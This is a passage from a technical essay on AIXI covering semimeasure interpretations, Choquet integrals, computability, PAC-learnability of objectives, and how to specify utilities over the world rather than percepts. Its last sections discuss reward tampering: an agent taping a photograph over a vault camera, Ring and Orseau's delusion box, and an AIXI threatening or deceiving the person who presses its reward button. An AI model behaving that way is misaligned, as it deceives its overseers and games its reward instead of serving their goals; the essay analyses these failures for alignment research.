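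Cole Wyeth finds the death reading somewhat forced, and gives two reasons in the post *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*. A simple program can stop after any prefix that is easy to describe, and most such prefixes have nothing to do with the agent's destruction. AIXI could also predict the destruction of its own hardware without expecting the percepts to end. It models the world from the outside, so it might predict a blank screen forever and actions that no longer have any effect. These are persuasive objections to treating the loss as an estimate of physical danger, but they don't affect the theorem that a reward-maximising agent acts as if a missing percept were worth 0.

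### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter propose another reading, in which the world continues after a program stops printing and only the program's predictions end. The missing probability then belongs to the continuations of the prefix, but nothing indicates how to divide it among them.

Under this reading, ν gives only a lower bound on the probability of each event. The compatible probability measures, those p with p(A) ≥ ν(A) for every event A, form a set called the core of ν. Any way of distributing the missing probability at each prefix over that prefix's infinite continuations gives a measure in the core.

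Different measures in the core give a policy different expected utilities, so the agent needs a rule for choosing among policies. Wyeth and Hutter study the Choquet integral, which Gustave Choquet introduced in 1954. For a non-negative utility u on infinite histories, it is

∮ u dν = ∫₀^∞ ν(u ≥ b) db.

The quantity ν(u ≥ b) is the probability that the utility is guaranteed to be at least b. It includes the missing probability at a prefix x only if every infinite continuation of x has utility at least b. If no probability is missing, the integral equals the ordinary expected value. If u can be negative, the definition has a second term, ∫ (ν(u ≥ b) − 1) db over negative b.

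The Choquet integral equals the lowest expected utility over all measures in the core. The guaranteed utility u̲(x) of a finite history x is the infimum of the utilities of its infinite continuations.

1. The missing probability L(x) counts at every level b up to u̲(x) and at none above it. It therefore contributes L(x) × u̲(x) to the integral.
2. A measure in the core must put this probability somewhere among the continuations of x, where the utility is at least u̲(x). So its expected utility is at least the integral.
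3. If u is continuous, some continuation of x has utility exactly u̲(x), by compactness. Putting all of L(x) on that continuation, for every x, gives a measure whose expected utility equals the integral.

An agent that maximises the Choquet integral thus chooses the policy with the best worst case. Wyeth imagines a malevolent being called Murphy who can move the missing probability to whichever continuations are worst. The name comes from other work on such agents.

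If u is a discounted sum and the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation has reward 0 at every step. The guaranteed utility of a prefix is then the discounted sum of its rewards, so the Choquet integral equals the standard value. Ordinary AIXI, with rewards from 0 to 1, therefore fits both readings equally well.

Under the death reading with general utilities, a designer can give a finite history any utility that continuity permits, including one well above that of its worst continuation. The Choquet integral instead always uses the worst continuation's utility, so it cannot represent an agent for which stopping is better than some ways of going on.

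### The perilous environment

An example from Wyeth and Hutter's paper shows how much the reading can matter. The agent can take a cautious action with reward 1 or a risky one with reward 2. Each time it takes the risky action, the environment stops with probability 1/2 before giving the reward. Step t has weight 1/2ᵗ.

The policy that is always cautious gets 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ⋯ = 1. The policy that always takes the risk receives its t-th reward with probability 1/2ᵗ, so its standard value is 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ⋯) = 2/3, which is worse than the cautious policy's.

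Wyeth and Hutter note that the Choquet value of the risky policy is higher than 2/3, because every possible reward is at least 1. In the worst continuation, the agent receives a reward of 1 at every remaining step.

| Percepts before the predictions stop | Probability | Rewards so far | Worst continuation adds | Guaranteed utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
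| 2 | 1/8 | 3/2 | 1/4 | 7/4 |
| t | 1/2ᵗ⁺¹ | 2 − 2/2ᵗ | 1/2ᵗ | 2 − 1/2ᵗ |

The Choquet value is the average of the last column, weighted by the probabilities. The 2s contribute 2, and the terms 1/2ᵗ subtract 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + ⋯ = 2/3, which leaves 4/3. The integral gives the same answer. The agent is guaranteed at least b with probability 1 for b up to 1, with probability 1/2 for b between 1 and 3/2, with probability 1/4 for b between 3/2 and 7/4, and so on, and the area under this staircase is 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + ⋯ = 4/3. No probability is missing under the cautious policy, so its value is still 1. The risky policy now ranks higher, so the supposedly pessimistic agent takes the risk every time.

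Subtracting the same amount from both rewards shows another difference.

| Cautious and risky reward | Standard value, cautious | Standard value, risky | Choquet value, cautious | Choquet value, risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 4/3 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| −1 and 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2/3 |

Under the standard value, the cautious policy is better in the first row and the risky policy is better in the other two. This is the sensitivity to where zero lies on the reward scale that Martin and colleagues found. Under the Choquet integral, the risky policy is better by 1/3 in every row, because the worst continuation shifts with the other rewards.

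However, the Choquet value depends on which rewards are possible at all. Suppose the designer adds a third reward c, lower than 1, which the perilous environment never gives. The worst continuation now gives c per step, and the risky policy's Choquet value becomes 2/3 + 2c/3. For c = 0 this is 2/3, so the cautious policy is better again. The two policies tie at c = 1/2. A reward that never occurs can therefore determine what the agent does, just by being in the percept alphabet. This is no less arbitrary than the position of zero, and a designer who uses either value has to consider endings when choosing the reward scale.

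### Approximating the value from below

The ignorance reading has a technical advantage. Wyeth and Hutter's main computability theorem assumes that the utility u on infinite histories is non-negative, continuous, and lower-semicomputable. It shows that if the probabilities that a policy and an environment jointly assign to prefixes are lower-semicomputable, so is the policy's Choquet value. If the environment is lower-semicomputable, so is the highest Choquet value that any policy achieves in it.

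The theorem covers some uncomputable utilities, such as the discounted utility with Specker's weights. Its proof has four main steps.

1. A program can approximate the guaranteed utility u̲(x) from below. If u̲(x) is greater than some rational number q, then on every infinite continuation of x, the program for u prints an estimate above q after reading finitely many symbols. By Kőnig's lemma, one finite length is enough for all continuations, so a search confirms in finite time that u̲(x) is at least q.
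2. For each n, replace the utility of a history by the guaranteed utility of its first n steps. Only finitely many prefixes now matter. The Choquet value rises if any of their probabilities or guaranteed utilities rises, so rising estimates of these numbers give rising estimates of the value.
3. As n grows, the guaranteed utility of a history's first n steps rises to the utility of the history. The approximate values therefore rise to the true one.
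4. For the best policy, note that there are only finitely many deterministic ways to act in the first n steps. A program can work on all of them in parallel for ever larger n and keep track of the highest lower bound it has found.

The first three steps require only lower semicontinuity, so they also work for the ever-pressed utility, whose Choquet value is the probability under ν that a press ever occurs. Upper semicontinuity ensures that an optimal policy exists.

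Wyeth and Hutter give only the idea of the proof. They released an updated version of the paper in December 2025. In a post about that version, *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth describes it as an early conference paper without complete proofs and advises most readers to wait for a fuller journal version.

The theorem can fail under the death reading. The probability that a history stops at x is ν(x) minus the total probability of the prefixes one step longer, so a program's estimate of it falls as its estimates of the subtracted terms rise. This is not a problem when rewards are non-negative, because the standard value is then a sum of non-negative numbers, each multiplied by a probability that a program can approximate from below.

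This protection fails if rewards can be negative. Suppose the possible rewards are −1 and 0, the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the environment begins by running some program P. If P halts, the environment gives a reward of −1 at step 1 and 0 at every later step. If P never halts, the agent receives no percept at all. The standard value is −1/2 if P halts and 0 if it doesn't. A program that printed rising estimates converging to this value would print one above −1/4 exactly when P never halts. Running P reveals when it halts, so running both programs would solve the halting problem.

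The Choquet value of the same environment avoids this difficulty. If P never halts, the missing probability counts as a reward of −1 forever, which is worth −1. A program can print −1 while P is running and switch to −1/2 if P halts.

### Which versions of AIXI a program can approximate

Leike and Hutter hold that an ideal agent should at least be limit-computable, because otherwise no program could approximate it, even with unlimited time. They give upper bounds on where several agents fall in the arithmetical hierarchy, which measures how uncomputable something is by the oracles a machine would need to compute it.

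| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, a computable probability measure | Limit-computable | Computable |
| AIXI with the standard (recursive) value | Limit-computable with a halting oracle | Limit-computable |
| AIXI with the original (iterative) value | Limit-computable with a stronger oracle | Limit-computable with a halting oracle |

The first row assumes a computable discount. For the iterative value, Leike and Hutter show that for some universal machines, no ordinary program can approximate even a nearly optimal policy. Their bounds for the second row are looser. In some lower-semicomputable environments, no exactly optimal policy that breaks ties by their fixed rule is limit-computable. For AIXI itself with the standard value, they show only that some versions are at least as hard to compute as the halting problem.

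Exact optimality is harder because of ties. If two actions have the same value, a program's estimates for them converge to the same number, and the action with the higher estimate may keep changing forever. The program can avoid this by keeping its current choice until another action's estimate is higher by more than a small tolerance. Once the estimates have nearly converged, every further switch is to an action with a higher true value, so the program switches only finitely many times.

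Leike and Hutter prove by contradiction that no version of AIXI is computable. If AIXI's policy were computable, there would be a computable environment that runs a copy of it, gives reward 0 as long as the agent acts like the copy, and gives reward 1 forever once the agent does anything else. This environment has some positive weight w in AIXI's mixture. If AIXI followed its own policy, it would receive reward 0 at every step and learn to expect a value close to 0. But deviating always has expected value at least w under the mixture, so AIXI would eventually prefer to deviate, which contradicts the assumption that its policy is optimal. Allowing a tolerance does not make AIXI computable in general either, because for some universal machines, every policy within 1/9 of optimal would solve the halting problem.

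Wyeth and Hutter's theorem does not make AIXI easier to approximate. A nearly optimal policy requires only limit-computable values, which Leike and Hutter had already established for nonnegative rewards. The agent's value after a prefix h is the expected reward from continuations of h divided by the probability of h. A program can approximate both quantities from below, but raising the estimate of the denominator lowers the ratio, so estimates of the ratio can rise or fall.

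The agent can avoid the division because all its options after h share the same denominator, but it still has only lower bounds on their values, which are not enough to rank them. The theorem shows that a program can approximate from below the values of many utilities other than discounted rewards. Wyeth and Hutter mention one use for this property, in proofs that AIXItl converges to AIXI. AIXItl is a computable version of AIXI that limits the length and running time of the programs it considers, and the proofs also depend on the strength of its proof system.

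Reflective oracles are another way to make the agent limit-computable. A version of AIXI whose environments can all consult such an oracle is no harder to compute than those environments, and some reflective oracles are limit-computable. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, consider this a better result than anyone has shown for ordinary AIXI without a tolerance, and think the approach may be underrated. The oracle also fills in the missing probability, in effect selecting one measure from the core of each semimeasure, so the agent needs no separate rule for endings.

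### Whether ignorance calls for pessimism

The ignorance reading does not by itself lead to the Choquet integral, because one can accept that the missing probability belongs to unknown continuations without assuming the worst of them. Wyeth and Hutter say so in their paper, and Wyeth sees "no obvious philosophical reason to be pessimistic" about such uncertainty.

An older alternative, Solomonoff normalisation, divides the probabilities of the possible next symbols by their sum, which distributes the missing probability among them in proportion to their existing probabilities. In the perilous environment, this removes the danger, and the risky policy has value 2, compared with 2/3 and 4/3 under the other two treatments.

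Normalising the universal mixture can improve its predictions. Suppose an adversary chooses every odd-numbered bit of a binary sequence, and each even-numbered bit repeats the one before it. A person can easily predict the copied bits, but *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures*, drawing on earlier work, reports that the unnormalised mixture can fail to predict them confidently on some sequences of this kind, while the normalised one always learns the pattern. Wyeth takes this as some support for treating the missing probability as unallocated. However, the normalised mixture is limit-computable but not lower-semicomputable, so the theorem about approximation from below does not apply to it.

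Wyeth also describes a possible technical reason for pessimism. Suppose a program can calculate the guaranteed utility of every prefix, and this utility doesn't depend on the agent's actions. Then for any simple prefix x, a short program behaves as expected until x and afterwards always prints the percept with the lowest guaranteed utility. The universal mixture gives short programs large weights, so it already assigns a substantial probability to the worst continuation. But if a program can also calculate the highest utility that remains possible, an equally short program produces the best continuation. The argument therefore supports a Hurwicz rule, which gives weight to both extremes, better than it supports the Choquet integral.

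A commenter on the post gave a different argument for pessimism: AIXI can't steer outcomes it doesn't understand, so those outcomes will be about average, which is much worse than what a capable agent would arrange. This is a good reason to expect less from the unknown than from a well-understood plan, but not to expect the worst possible continuation, as the Choquet integral assumes. When very bad outcomes are possible but unlikely, the worst case can be far worse than the average.

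## Which objectives over infinite histories can be learned

No fixed number of steps is enough for AIXI to act well in every computable environment. Reinforcement learning researchers often want a guarantee that the learner will probably have a good policy after a number of trials set in advance. Whether this is possible depends partly on the objective, their term for a utility function over histories. The guarantee is possible for continuous objectives but not for "eventually reach the goal".

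### A guarantee after finitely many trials

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, an environment with finitely many states in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The learner is given the states and actions but not these probabilities. It tries actions, observes the resulting states, and can return to the starting state at any time. After N steps it must commit to a policy.

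A learning algorithm is probably approximately correct (PAC) for an objective if, for any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, there is a number of samples N after which its policy has an expected utility within ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ. N can depend on ε, δ, the objective and the numbers of states and actions. It can't depend on the transition probabilities, because the learner doesn't know them, so the same N has to work for all of them. An objective is PAC-learnable if such an algorithm exists for it.

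### Two worlds that no fixed number of trials can separate

Suppose an agent starts in state g and wants to reach a goal h eventually. There is also a trap q, and the agent can never leave h or q. In world 1, action a leads to h with probability p and action b leads to q with probability p. In world 2, the effects of a and b are swapped. Otherwise, in both worlds, the agent stays in g and can choose again. The best policy always takes the action that can lead to h, and it succeeds with probability 1 for any p > 0.

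*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) uses this pair of worlds to show that the goal is not PAC-learnable. Until the learner sees an exit from g, its observations are equally likely in both worlds. Any exit that leads to h in one world leads to q in the other, so a policy's chances of success in the two worlds add up to 1, and no policy is good in both. A learner that has seen no exit can only guess, and in at least one of the worlds it guesses wrong at least half the time.

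The probability of seeing no exit in N tries is (1 − p)ᴺ, and half of this must be at most δ, so N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p). For δ = 0.1, the learner needs at least 16 tries if p = 0.1, 161 if p = 0.01, 1,609 if p = 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no N is enough for every p.

The theorem covers all goals written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which combines statements about the current state with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". One such goal is that a pole always stays upright. An LTL goal is PAC-learnable if and only if some fixed number of initial steps is enough, in every history, to determine whether the goal is met.

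Yang and colleagues prove that the other goals are not learnable by turning each one into the problem of reaching h. For "the pole always stays up", let the pole be up in g and h and down in q. The agent leaves g with probability 1, so it achieves the goal exactly when it reaches h. The construction works because the history "up, up, up, …" meets the goal, but a fall could still follow any prefix of it. Every LTL goal that can't be settled within a fixed number of steps has a history like this, at which the objective is discontinuous.

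The paper also reports tests of published algorithms for such goals. In the two worlds above, with p between 0.1 and 0.001, the algorithms learned nearly optimal policies when given enough samples, but they needed more samples as p fell. A user who doesn't know p can't tell whether an algorithm has had enough.

### Cutting the history short

In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang and colleagues prove that any uniformly continuous objective can be learned from finitely many samples. They choose a length H such that the first H steps determine the utility to within ε/3. They then assign each prefix of length H the utility of one of its continuations, such as the one that repeats a fixed state and action forever. The resulting problem ends at step H, when the agent receives its only reward, which depends on the whole prefix. If each prefix is treated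 as a state, an existing PAC algorithm can find a policy within ε/3 of the best for this shortened problem.

That policy is within ε of the best for the original objective, because the shortening can overstate the chosen policy's value by ε/3 and understate the best policy's value by ε/3. (The paper allots ε/2 to each error, but there are three errors to add up.)

A two-state example shows why rare transitions stop being a problem. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) discusses an agent that should stay in its initial state s₀ forever. One action always keeps it there, and the other moves it to a second state with probability p. Suppose the agent can never return to s₀ after leaving, and the learner doesn't know which action is risky.

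An agent that always takes the risky action stays in s₀ forever with probability 1 if p = 0 and with probability 0 if p > 0. If the agent instead gets a reward of 1 for each step in s₀, and step t has weight 0.01 × 0.99ᵗ⁻¹, the risky policy is worth 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99p), which changes gradually with p, and the safe policy is worth 1.

| p | Chance that the risky policy stays forever | Discounted value of the risky policy | Tries for a 90% chance of seeing an exit |
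|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.092 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.503 | 230 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.910 | 2,302 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0.990 | 23,025 |

Suppose the learner wants a discounted value within 0.1 of the best with probability 0.9. It can try one action 2,051 times, then reject that action if it ever led out of s₀ and adopt it otherwise. If p is greater than about 0.00112, the learner will detect a risky action with probability at least 0.9. If p is smaller, adopting the risky action lowers the value by less than 0.1, so 2,051 tries are enough for every p.

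Uniform continuity limits the number of samples a learner needs, but the learner may still be unable to compute H or the utilities. For example, under a discounted utility with Specker's weights, a learner with an oracle for the utilities would need only finitely many samples, but no program can compute those utilities. Yang and colleagues prove that if the objective is computable, a program can find H, evaluate the prefixes and learn a nearly optimal policy in finitely many computation steps.

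A table with an entry for every record can be finite but impractically large. Records of length 7 determine one of the earlier discounted utilities to within 0.01, and records of length 459 determine another. With two states and two actions, there are 16,384 records of length 7 and about 10²⁷⁶ of length 459. An objective that depends arbitrarily on the past may require such a table, but ordinary discounted rewards don't, because the current state contains everything the agent needs.

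Continuity is also not necessary for learnability. Consider the uncomputable objective that is 0 on the sequence abaabaaab… and 1 on every other sequence. In a finite-state environment, every policy has an expected utility of 1, so every policy is optimal and the objective is trivially learnable. Yang and colleagues know of no objective in the literature that is learnable for such a reason.

### Replacing the goal with a discounted one

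One response to the impossibility result is to change the goal. Yang and colleagues analyse a version of temporal logic, which Littman and others introduced in 2017, in which "eventually" and "always" expire with a fixed probability at each step. If "eventually" has a 1% chance of expiring at each step, success after a long delay counts for little, and the first 459 steps determine the utility to within 0.01. For a goal with two such operators, the paper's bound rises to 46,050 steps because it relies on both operators expiring at the same step, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000.

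Discounting the goal can change which policy is best. Suppose one action reaches the goal at step 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends in a trap, while another always reaches it, but only at step 20. If success at step t is worth 0.99ᵗ, the risky action is worth 0.89 and the certain one 0.82. A discount factor closer to 1 would favour the certain action, but a longer delay would bring the mistake back. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) cites a general result by Alur and others that no translation of "eventually reach the goal" into discounted rewards preserves even nearly optimal policies in every environment.

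### Knowing something about the environment

A learner can keep the original goal if it knows something about the transition probabilities. In the two-state case, 2,302 tries of one action are enough for 90% confidence if the learner knows that p is at least 0.001. Several PAC algorithms rely on a known lower bound on the smallest nonzero transition probability.

Perez and colleagues use a different quantity, the ε-recurrence time. An agent that takes a fixed action in each state eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. The ε-recurrence time is the number of steps after which, whatever those fixed actions are, the agent has visited every state in such a group twice with probability at least 1 − ε. By then, its record usually shows how it will behave forever.

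The algorithm takes the recurrence time as input and treats any action it has tried too few times as if it led straight to success, so the policy that looks best keeps trying unfamiliar actions. The number of samples it needs is polynomial in the recurrence time, the numbers of states and actions, 1/ε and 1/δ. A lower bound on the transition probabilities also gives a loose upper bound on the recurrence time. For the two-state case with p = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, this upper bound is about 12 million steps, while the true recurrence time is about 2,300.

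For goals of the form "eventually", a bound on the average length of successful attempts also helps. If successful attempts take at most L steps on average, then by Markov's inequality the probability of a first success after step H is at most L/H. With L = 50, stopping at step 1,000 lowers the probability of success by at most 0.05. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) applies this kind of quantity, called expected conditional distance, to games.

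These assumptions are reasonable when engineers know the system well, for example because they built it. They are much less useful for an agent learning in an unfamiliar environment, because the agent's own data can't rule out transitions too rare to have appeared in it.

### Learning at an unknown rate

Palasamudram and colleagues give an algorithm that does not require such knowledge. At stage k, it assumes that every nonzero transition probability is at least 1/2ᵏ. It collects enough samples that, if the assumption is true, its policy is within 1/2ᵏ of optimal with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.

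The assumption is true from some stage onward. Only finitely many policies take a fixed action in each state, so there is a gap between the best value and the next best. Once the tolerance is smaller than this gap, any such policy that is optimal to within the tolerance must be exactly optimal. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 the algorithm fails only finitely often, and after some stage all its policies are optimal.

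In the example with g, h and q, if p = 0.001, the assumption holds from stage 10. The probability of any failure from then on is at most 1/1024 + 1/2048 + ⋯ = 1/512. But a learner that doesn't know p can't tell that stage 10 is late enough. As with a limit-computable utility, the answers converge, but nobody knows when they have stopped changing. On nine benchmarks, the policies reached their final quality at a median of stage 2. On one of them, the algorithm's upper and lower bounds on the value began to converge only around stage 16, so it had found a good policy long before it could confirm that the policy was good.

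When calculating those bounds, the algorithm has to avoid a mistake much like the procrastination paradox. Suppose two states lead only to each other and neither is the goal. If the upper bound on each state's chance of success starts at 1, both bounds stay at 1 after every update, because each is calculated from the other. The algorithm detects such loops, merges each into a single state, and gives that state the value 0 if it has no exit and does not contain the goal.

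The result extends to other temporal goals in finite-state environments, including "infinitely often". Palasamudram and colleagues note that the best chance of achieving such a goal equals the best chance of reaching a state from which some policy achieves it with probability 1. By contrast, no program can approximate "infinitely often" on arbitrary histories, even in the limit.

*Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) instead bounds regret, the total amount by which the learner does worse than an optimal policy. The learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average regret per episode tends to zero. However, the bound is in terms of episodes and does not limit the number of steps. In the example with g, h and q, a single episode that continues until the agent leaves g is enough to learn the right action, but it lasts 1/p steps on average.

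### Environments without a small set of states

AIXI's environments can depend on the whole history, so the agent may never be in the same situation twice and can't estimate transition probabilities by counting. *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) studies a learner that knows only that its environment is one of N possibilities, each of which may depend on the history in any way. The algorithm looks for a policy for which the remaining environments predict different rewards, follows it for a while, and rules out an environment when the rewards it predicts are too far from those received.

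With discounted rewards, the algorithm is nearly optimal with high probability at all but N/(ε²(1 − γ)³) steps, up to constants and logarithmic factors, where γ is the discount factor. The method also works for an infinite class of environments if finitely many of them approximate all the others, which is true of any compact class. According to *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012), the Markov decision processes with a given number of states form such a class.

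The class of all computable environments is not compact, and Lattimore and colleagues point out that no learner has a uniform finite bound on its bad steps across this class. If someone proposes a limit of a million bad steps for any deterministic learner, we can list the actions the learner would take over two million steps if it received no reward, then build an environment that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent departs from the list. The list is finite, so the environment is computable even if the learner is not. The learner gets no reward for two million steps, although it could have had one at every step.

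A continuous utility is therefore not enough to give AIXI a PAC guarantee. But a PAC guarantee must hold in every environment, and an agent with a prior may accept a guarantee that holds with high probability according to its own beliefs. In the example with g, h and q, suppose the agent assigns at most a 5% probability to p being below 0.001. By its own beliefs, it then has at least a 90% chance of finding the best action in 2,995 tries. Someone who thinks p is probably much smaller would have no reason to accept that figure.

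### Scoring policies instead of histories

Scoring policies can be impossible even with complete knowledge of every possible world. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) compares policies by the evidence they collect. One policy explores at least as well as another if, for any finite part of the second policy's experience, some random procedure can turn a long enough record of the first policy's experience into one with nearly the same distribution. The same procedure must work in every possible world.

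Their Proposition J.1 concerns two worlds that differ in one hidden bit. Waiting always returns 0, and the action "reveal" returns the bit. Policy R reveals at the first step and then waits, while policy W always waits. R explores strictly better, because nobody can recover the bit from W's record.

For any program e, we can define a policy that waits while simulating e for more and more steps, and reveals once if it finds that e has halted. The policy always chooses its next action in finite time. If e never halts, the policy behaves exactly like W. If e halts, the policy eventually learns the bit, and because the ordering allows any finite delay, it explores exactly as well as R.

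Suppose that a policy always scores at least as high as another if it explores at least as well, and that R scores higher than W. The new policy must then have R's score if e halts and W's score if it doesn't. A program that could calculate the score of every computable policy to any desired precision would therefore solve the halting problem.

The ever-pressed utility is uncomputable for a different reason: a program can read only part of a history. A program that scores a policy receives the policy's entire code, which is finite, and in this case it also knows both worlds. It therefore has all the relevant information, but it can't always determine whether the code will ever reveal the bit.

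The score also does not have to be the expected utility of a history. A 0 after "reveal" is informative only because the other world would have returned 1, so the value of this evidence depends on what would have happened in both worlds.

If we assign a utility of 1/2ᵗ to first revealing at step t, the utility is computable from the history, and a program can calculate it for any computable policy by running the policy for enough steps. But it favours early revelation, so it does not respect the ordering, which treats all finite delays alike.

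The proposition still allows an agent to choose well. Revealing at once is a best policy in these two worlds, and an agent can find it without scoring every alternative. Viteri and colleagues add that a program may still be able to approximate particular scores from below.

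## What the constraints mean for writing values down

Continuity and computability restrict how a utility function may depend on the record it takes as input, but they don't determine what that record should contain. Anyone who writes down a utility function has to choose that too. The record could contain only what the agent observes, or it could also describe the world that produces those observations.

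### Two worlds behind one camera

Suppose an agent must keep a diamond in a vault that nobody will ever open. At each step, a camera inside shows the agent either a diamond or an empty shelf. The designers care about the diamond itself, so they want utility to be a discounted sum, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, over the steps at which the diamond is in the vault. But the agent's record contains only percepts, so the designers instead use the steps at which the camera shows a diamond. Both sums are continuous and computable, the first from a record of what is in the vault and the second from a record of what the camera shows.

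At the start, the agent chooses between two policies. If it guards the vault, a thief who hasn't yet succeeded has a 0.1 probability of succeeding at each step. If it tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens and leaves, that probability is 0.5.

| Policy | Expected utility from the camera | Expected utility from the diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Guard the vault | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Tape up the photograph and leave | 1 | 0.33 |

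An agent that maximises the first sum tapes up the photograph. Since nobody opens the vault, no later percept will count against this choice.

Including the agent's actions in the record helps somewhat, because the utility function can then penalise covering the lens, but the designers would have to anticipate every trick. Some worlds also remain indistinguishable. If a thief tapes up the photograph before the first step, the agent's actions and percepts can be the same whether the thief then takes the diamond or leaves it there forever. The diamond is worth 0 in one world and 1 in the other, so any function of actions and percepts is wrong by at least 1/2 in one of them.

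Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied a general version of the photograph, a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter its own observations. *Model-based Utility Functions* summarises their argument about agents that maximise reward. Suppose the agent assigns probability P to the box existing, and the box would give it the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Using the box is then worth at least P. If the agent can get only 0.8 per step without using the box in a world where it exists, not using it is worth at most 0.8P + (1 − P). Using the box is therefore better once P exceeds 5/6, and an agent that explores a world with such a box can become more confident than that.

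### Inferring what the camera does not show

Hibbard proposes that an agent first infer a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculate utility from the model's internal states. If the actions and observations leave the state uncertain, the agent averages utility over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities.

In the vault example, an agent that taped up the photograph would know that the camera no longer gave it any information about the diamond. Its probability that the diamond was still there would halve at each step, so it values this policy at 0.33 and guards the vault instead. Its utility is still a function of the record, but it has to depend on actions as well as percepts, because a guarded diamond and a photograph produce the same percepts.

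Hibbard illustrates the idea with two small environments. In one, three binary variables run through a fixed cycle, but at each step there is a 1% chance that one of them takes the wrong value. The agent sees two of the variables, can overwrite both readings, and gets utility 1 whenever its action matches the third. Overwriting the readings would make it lose track of the third variable, so it leaves them alone. In the other, the agent predicts a variable that can change only at every fourth step. In the long run, it is right 87.5% of the time if it leaves its readings alone, but only half the time if it overwrites them.

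Both agents have a direct reason to keep watching, because they score by guessing correctly. Hibbard notes that this reason disappears once an agent has learned a deterministic environment. The vault agent doesn't depend on such a reason, because taping up the photograph doesn't affect the diamond and so gains the agent nothing.

An agent might also replace its utility function with one that is easier to satisfy. Hibbard proves that an agent won't do this if it discounts at a constant rate, changes itself only for a strict improvement, and has a program that the environment can't read or alter. The agent judges every change by its current utility function, so satisfying a different one doesn't in itself count as an improvement.

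The designers must write the utility function before the agent has a model, which is the harder part. So they have to write a specification, such as "the variable that the agent does not observe", and rely on the agent to match it to something in the model it learns. Exactly one variable fits this description in Hibbard's first environment, but in others none or several might. Hibbard concludes that the method can't work in arbitrary environments, but expects it to work in the physical world, where designers know enough to write good specifications.

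If the model is finite and the matching procedure always halts, a program can compute the utility of any finite record. Discounting these utilities with known weights then gives a computable utility function on infinite histories, even if the procedure matches "diamond" to the wrong thing, such as the photograph.

### Valuing the program behind the percepts

In 2012, Heinisch, posting as Anja, proposed replacing AIXI's rewards with a utility function over actions and percepts. In Heinisch's example, AIXI gets a reward whenever a man called Bob pushes a button, so a clever enough AIXI might threaten or deceive Bob instead of doing what he wants. A utility function removes the button, but Heinisch acknowledged that this leaves the hard question of how to recognise and describe the patterns we value.

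Mennen replied in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012) that such a function still depends only on what the agent can see and do. AIXI already considers every program that might be generating its percepts. Such a program, together with the agent's actions, determines everything that happens, including inside a closed vault. Mennen therefore makes utility a function U(q, y) of the program q and the infinite sequence of actions y. The agent maximises the average of U over all programs that fit its percepts so far, weighting a program of length ℓ in proportion to 1/2ˡ.

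Mennen found that this agent can fail like one with the later-is-better utility, by putting off an action forever because acting later always has higher expected utility. To prevent this, Mennen assumes that U is bounded and, for each program q, continuous in the actions. A best policy then exists, and the agent finds it by always choosing an action that keeps the highest achievable expected utility as high as possible. For anyone who rejects continuity, Mennen suggests choosing a tiny ε at the first step and then always following a policy whose expected utility is within ε of the supremum.

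This assumption is weaker than continuity on histories over a finite alphabet, because different programs can have different horizons. For example, the utility under the k-th program could depend only on the action at step k + 1, so no fixed number of steps is enough for every program. But for any ε > 0, finitely many programs carry all but ε of the weight, and the longest of their horizons is enough for all of them. The remaining programs can change the expected utility only slightly, because U is bounded.

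Continuity in the actions does not make U computable, even though the utility program receives the complete text of q. Suppose the agent can accept or decline a bet at step 1. Declining is worth 1/2. Accepting is worth 1 if q ever writes a certain mark in a part of its memory that the agent can't affect, and 0 otherwise. This utility depends on only one action, so it is continuous in the actions, but computing it for every q would solve the halting problem.

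Heinisch later compared the two proposals, using a separate utility function U_ν for each environment ν. For an agent that looks a fixed number of steps ahead, the following function of the record h leads to the same choices:

U(h) = Σ w(ν) ν(h) U_ν(h) / ξ(h).

Here w(ν) is the weight of environment ν, and ξ is the universal mixture. The formula averages the utilities of the environments that could have produced h, much as Hibbard's agent averages over hidden states. A utility function over records can therefore represent caring about the diamond. But the function's values depend on the agent's beliefs, so designers who wrote it down directly would have to do all the agent's inference in advance. Because the formula divides by ξ, U is in general only limit-computable, even if programs can approximate every U_ν from below.

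Heinisch also proved that an agent with a well-specified utility function does not build a delusion box. Most of the difficulty lies in meeting the proof's assumption that the designers have identified every environment in which the box works and have given its use there a utility of 0.

### Finding a diamond in an unfamiliar program

The programs AIXI considers have no common format for representing the world. One may store the position of every atom, another a quantum wave function, and a third a compressed file that it unpacks as needed. A rule that finds diamonds in the first program would not find them in the other two.

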